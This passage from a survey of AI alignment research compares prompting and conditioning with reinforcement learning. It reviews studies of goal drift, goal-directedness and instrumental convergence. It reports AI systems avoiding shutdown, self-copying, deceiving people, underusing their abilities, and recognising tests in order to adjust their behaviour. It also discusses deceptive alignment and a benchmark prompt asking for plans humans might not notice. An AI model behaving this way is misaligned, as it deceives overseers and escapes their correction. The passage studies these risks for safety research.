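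Critics reply that both methods produce a policy, a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Training a model to predict human writing also produces a policy, one that imitates people, who are agents. Selecting a model for high reward does not prove that the model seeks reward. The evidence that RLHF reduces variety is mixed, since text-davinci-002 became repetitive without any RLHF. Conditioning may perform worse, because predicting the whole range of highly rated text is harder than finding one answer that scores well.

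A related argument for models with no goals of their own is that they should be easier to inspect. Suppose a probe estimates from a model's activations whether the model is being honest. Developers train one model by reinforcement learning to satisfy the probe, then train a second to imitate the first one's text. Both models write the same answers, but the probe is less trustworthy on the first because training has pushed that model's activations towards whatever the probe classifies as honest.

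This is a good argument against training on the output of a tool that is also needed for monitoring, but a weaker one against RLHF, which normally rewards text rather than activations. Sceptics also point out that a predictor imitating a liar produces the same lies as a model that has learned to lie, and that in both cases the outputs have predictable effects on the reader. They concede that imitation has one clear advantage, which is that nothing about faithful imitation would lead a model to do what its demonstrators would never do, while reinforcement learning may produce a new and harmful way to score well.

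### The hazards of conditioning a predictor

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023) consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from language models, but they describe serious hazards. A prompt can specify only what appears in the text, not what is true. For example, a prompt for an article titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" may produce an article that only claims to contain one, a piece of fiction, or an article by someone other than the author the user had in mind.

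The risk that a predictor will imitate a hostile AI grows as the request becomes more ambitious. Suppose a predictor initially assigns a 99.99% chance that a human wrote a document and a 0.01% chance that a hostile AI did. If a human would produce a convincing solution one time in a million and the AI one time in a hundred, then a prompt that presents such a solution raises the probability of the AI author to about 50%. Even an entirely accurate predictor can therefore write what a hostile AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for predictions of what humans would produce without AI to reduce this risk.

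They still see an advantage in prediction as a training goal, because once a model understands the world, prediction is much simpler to specify than "satisfy human preferences". They think a more complicated goal leaves more room for deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and behaves well in training only because that helps it later. Predicting the next word also doesn't directly reward planning far ahead. But a model that predicts people well must be able to represent their long-term plans, and further training might lead it to use that ability to make plans of its own.

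Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether RLHF has this effect. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that an RLHF-trained model is still a predictor, and that the training has only selected the condition under which it predicts. They consider this plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is true, choosing a safe condition matters for both approaches, but if it is false, changing the condition may not stop the trained model from pursuing its own objective. The formula for the tilted distribution can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because two networks with the same outputs on the training prompts may compute them differently.

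### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to a maximiser, which always picks the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer reduces the danger by optimising less. It takes a base distribution of actions that people trust, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10%, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

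A quantilizer can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q. If q = 0.01, a disastrous action with a probability of one in a million under the base distribution has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the quantilizer. If the base distribution's expected hidden harm is c, the quantilizer's is at most c/q. This guarantee is useful only if c is small, and even a very rare disaster can account for most of c if there is no limit to how bad it can be.

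*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the base distribution, with a prompt asking what a good person would do. According to the post, this probably doesn't help much, because a smaller q makes both dangerous actions and useful but unusual ones more likely. The base distribution itself may not be safe, since the prompt could make the model imitate someone who only believes they are good. With many samples, one might come from a simulated AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Picking from the top one in 1,000 also takes about 1,000 samples, so the post suggests that a larger model trained for longer may be a better use of compute.

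A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than full optimisation when the base distribution is already safe and the task doesn't need an extreme action. They aren't meant to improve on the base distribution's safety. This is a fair defence, but it limits quantilizers to tasks where a good answer is already reasonably likely. The same commenter suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the sampling. That would put the goal back in the weights, and the original guarantee would no longer cover prompts outside the training set.

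### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A model may fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result given the model's abilities − random result).

Suppose a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and an 18 cm tower by making full use of its abilities. If it builds a 17.1 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 2.1/3, or 0.7. A weak model can score 1 by making full use of its limited abilities.

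The experiments used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that well. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while random errors and irrelevant text interrupted it.

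Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

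Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that the answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated potential, so prompting could change how hard the model tried but didn't make it try its hardest.

The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the measure captures something general. But the estimate of a model's ability is accurate only if the model tries hard in the short tests. If it also holds back there, the estimate will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. The models had all been through post-training, which may have encouraged short answers and quick completion. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in the prompt, so they can't say whether RLHF would have made the models more or less goal-directed.

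### Drifting from the goal in long runs

In a long run, everything that has happened since the prompt can also affect whether the model keeps pursuing its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four post-trained models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received emails and news articles with arguments for an opposing goal, such as higher profits, but no instruction to switch goals.

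The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a short prompt, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the assigned goal the "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift in every case.

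Arike and colleagues then made the task harder by having the models pursue profits as a temporary step towards reducing emissions, then switch back without a reminder. Even with the forceful prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no new investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, some of which had more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking before the switch. However, it sometimes failed to sell all of its old high-emission shares.

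The length of the text was probably not the main cause of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was usually much lower. When they filled the models' earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting that explanation were not statistically significant.

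If the explanation is right, a steered agent can gradually create examples that work against its prompt. Starting each call with a fresh prompt, as many search programs do, should reduce this effect. Training might help the model resist it, but Arike and colleagues did not test goals learned in training. They noticed that the emails were most distracting when they appealed to the model to be helpful, harmless or honest. Existing post-training may therefore have made the models easier to distract from the assigned goal.

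The tests used older models, and Arike and colleagues warn that their simulation is too simple to measure drift reliably in stronger ones. The useful result for current systems is the method of testing whether an agent switches back to its original goal, since an agent that merely repeats its earlier actions can seem to follow its goal closely until it has to change them.

### Looking for a goal inside the model

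In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and examined its activations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained reasoning model, to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. The model could see the whole grid, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance.

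A useless key did distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short paths, it picked up a key on one of them 67.3% of the time, and its success rate was 71.4%, against 75.5% without the key. Perhaps it had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. A distraction test therefore needs both irrelevant noise and objects that look useful.

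Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, or probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. On the reconstructed grid, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct. Some failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from abandoning the goal.

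The evidence for that explanation is limited. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, fewer than the roughly 87% optimal on the real one. Many positions have two good moves, so some mistakes would match the reconstruction by chance. A probe can detect information about a goal, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention. When the researchers altered activations to move the represented goal, the model's actions changed only if they altered every layer at once.

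The probes also predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% of the time from activations before it had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The activations thus contained some information about the model's upcoming actions. But the prompt had supplied the goal, so finding a plan for reaching it is not evidence that the weights contain a goal independent of the prompt.

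### Steering and training towards the same targets

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison. They asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named the attributes to change, and the rest were supposed to stay the same.

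Suppose a user asks a model to make a text 0.4 harder to read, on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing its formality. The model's rewrite is 0.3 harder to read and 0.4 more formal. The steering error is the distance from the target, √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score is the unwanted change divided by the total change, 0.4/√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.8.

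Side effects were large even for strong models. Chang and colleagues tried more detailed instructions and warnings not to change anything else. Some of these prompts reduced Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. With best-of-4, the same model had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single answer from GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of drafts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

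They then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, using steering error as a penalty. This test covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts outside the training set. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
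| Original model, best-of-128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only on miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only on side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The trained model had a much lower steering error with a single answer than best-of-128 did. Both methods used the same exact score, so a faulty reward model can't explain the gap. But training did not reduce average side effects. The paper's text reports average side effects of 0.121 after training, but its table lists 0.160 for the trained model and 0.121 for best-of-128.

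The original model copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoided side effects but didn't make the requested change. The trained model never did this. Training only against side effects produced the lowest side-effect score but the worst steering error. That model's miscalibration averaged 1.463, while a model that changed nothing would score 1, so it must sometimes have moved the text in the wrong direction or more than twice as far as requested.

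The researchers also asked the model to change both attributes at once, which its training had not included. Models tend to make harder texts more formal, so a request for harder and less formal text goes against that tendency. Before training, side effects averaged 0.216 for requests that matched the tendency and 0.330 for those that opposed it. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as better independent control of the two attributes, but the gap closed mainly because side effects grew on requests that matched the tendency.

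Chang and colleagues call Llama 3.1 8B the "base model" because they had not yet trained it by reinforcement learning. It was almost certainly a post-trained version, since it could already follow rewriting requests. Because the goal varied with each request, training made the model better at following such requests rather than giving it a lasting preference for formal or difficult prose.

### Whether reinforcement learning encourages power-seeking

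Goals in a model's weights are most worrying if they lead it to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources, influence or protection from shutdown. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for signs of it during the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model.

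The test set, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. One prompt puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and asks for its plans, including steps that humans might not notice. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour. As a check, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses.

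| Stage of training | Instrumental responses (of 76) | Rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, final | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88.2% |

The final rate is lower than the rate after supervised fine-tuning. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for this reduction, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for the same two kinds of test. A simpler calculation also supports a real difference. The verdict changed on 16 tasks, from instrumental to not instrumental on 13 and the other way on three. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

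The early rise during RLVR is much less certain. RLVR began from the DPO model, after most of the rise had already happened, and added six more instrumental responses by step 200. That step had the highest rate of the 13 intermediate checkpoints tested, and the two judges agreed on little more than half of its responses. The overall fall during RLVR, from 29 instrumental responses to nine, is clearer.

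The fall may have occurred because rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Alternatively, training may only have made the model less likely to write about such plans. Changes in the length of the model's reasoning could also have affected the scores, because the researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which may be too short for a reasoning model to finish. The result would not necessarily hold for rewards that a model can earn by cheating, as Hacker-Opus showed.

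A larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed a similar fall between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues did not test it at the stages in between, so they would have missed any early rise.

Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing finished models from different developers can't isolate the effect of that training, because the models also differ in size and data. Comparing checkpoints of one model works better, but the first checkpoint here had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and nobody steered it towards the rewards that RLVR later used.

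### A direct test of steering against training

None of these experiments compares steering and training from the same true base model towards the same goal. They therefore don't directly test whether RLHF makes a predictor more like an agent, whether a trained goal survives distraction better than a prompted one, or whether a frozen predictor is easier to inspect and redirect. Chang and colleagues compare the two approaches fairly on accuracy, but they start from a post-trained model and use only short rewriting tasks.

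A direct test could use one base model and one score to produce four systems: one steered by a prompt, one steered by best-of-n, one trained to continue from a high rating, and one trained by RLHF. The rating-conditioned model has changed weights but is still trained to predict text, so comparing it with the RLHF model would help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of changing the weights.

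The researchers would first adjust the systems until their answers to ordinary prompts were equally good, as judged by a scorer that none of the systems had been optimised against. They could then add tempting but useless objects, emails arguing for another goal, and long runs in which the agent must switch tasks and return. Finally, they would remove the goal from the prompt, turn off any selection, and ask for the opposite. A system that keeps pursuing the old goal after a clear request to stop has failed, even if it resisted the emails.

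Such tests may not reveal how a capable model behaves in normal use. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Some of the tasks should therefore look like ordinary work, with no visible grader. Researchers could also probe the activations of all four systems, but they would need to show that changing a goal represented in the activations changes what the system does.
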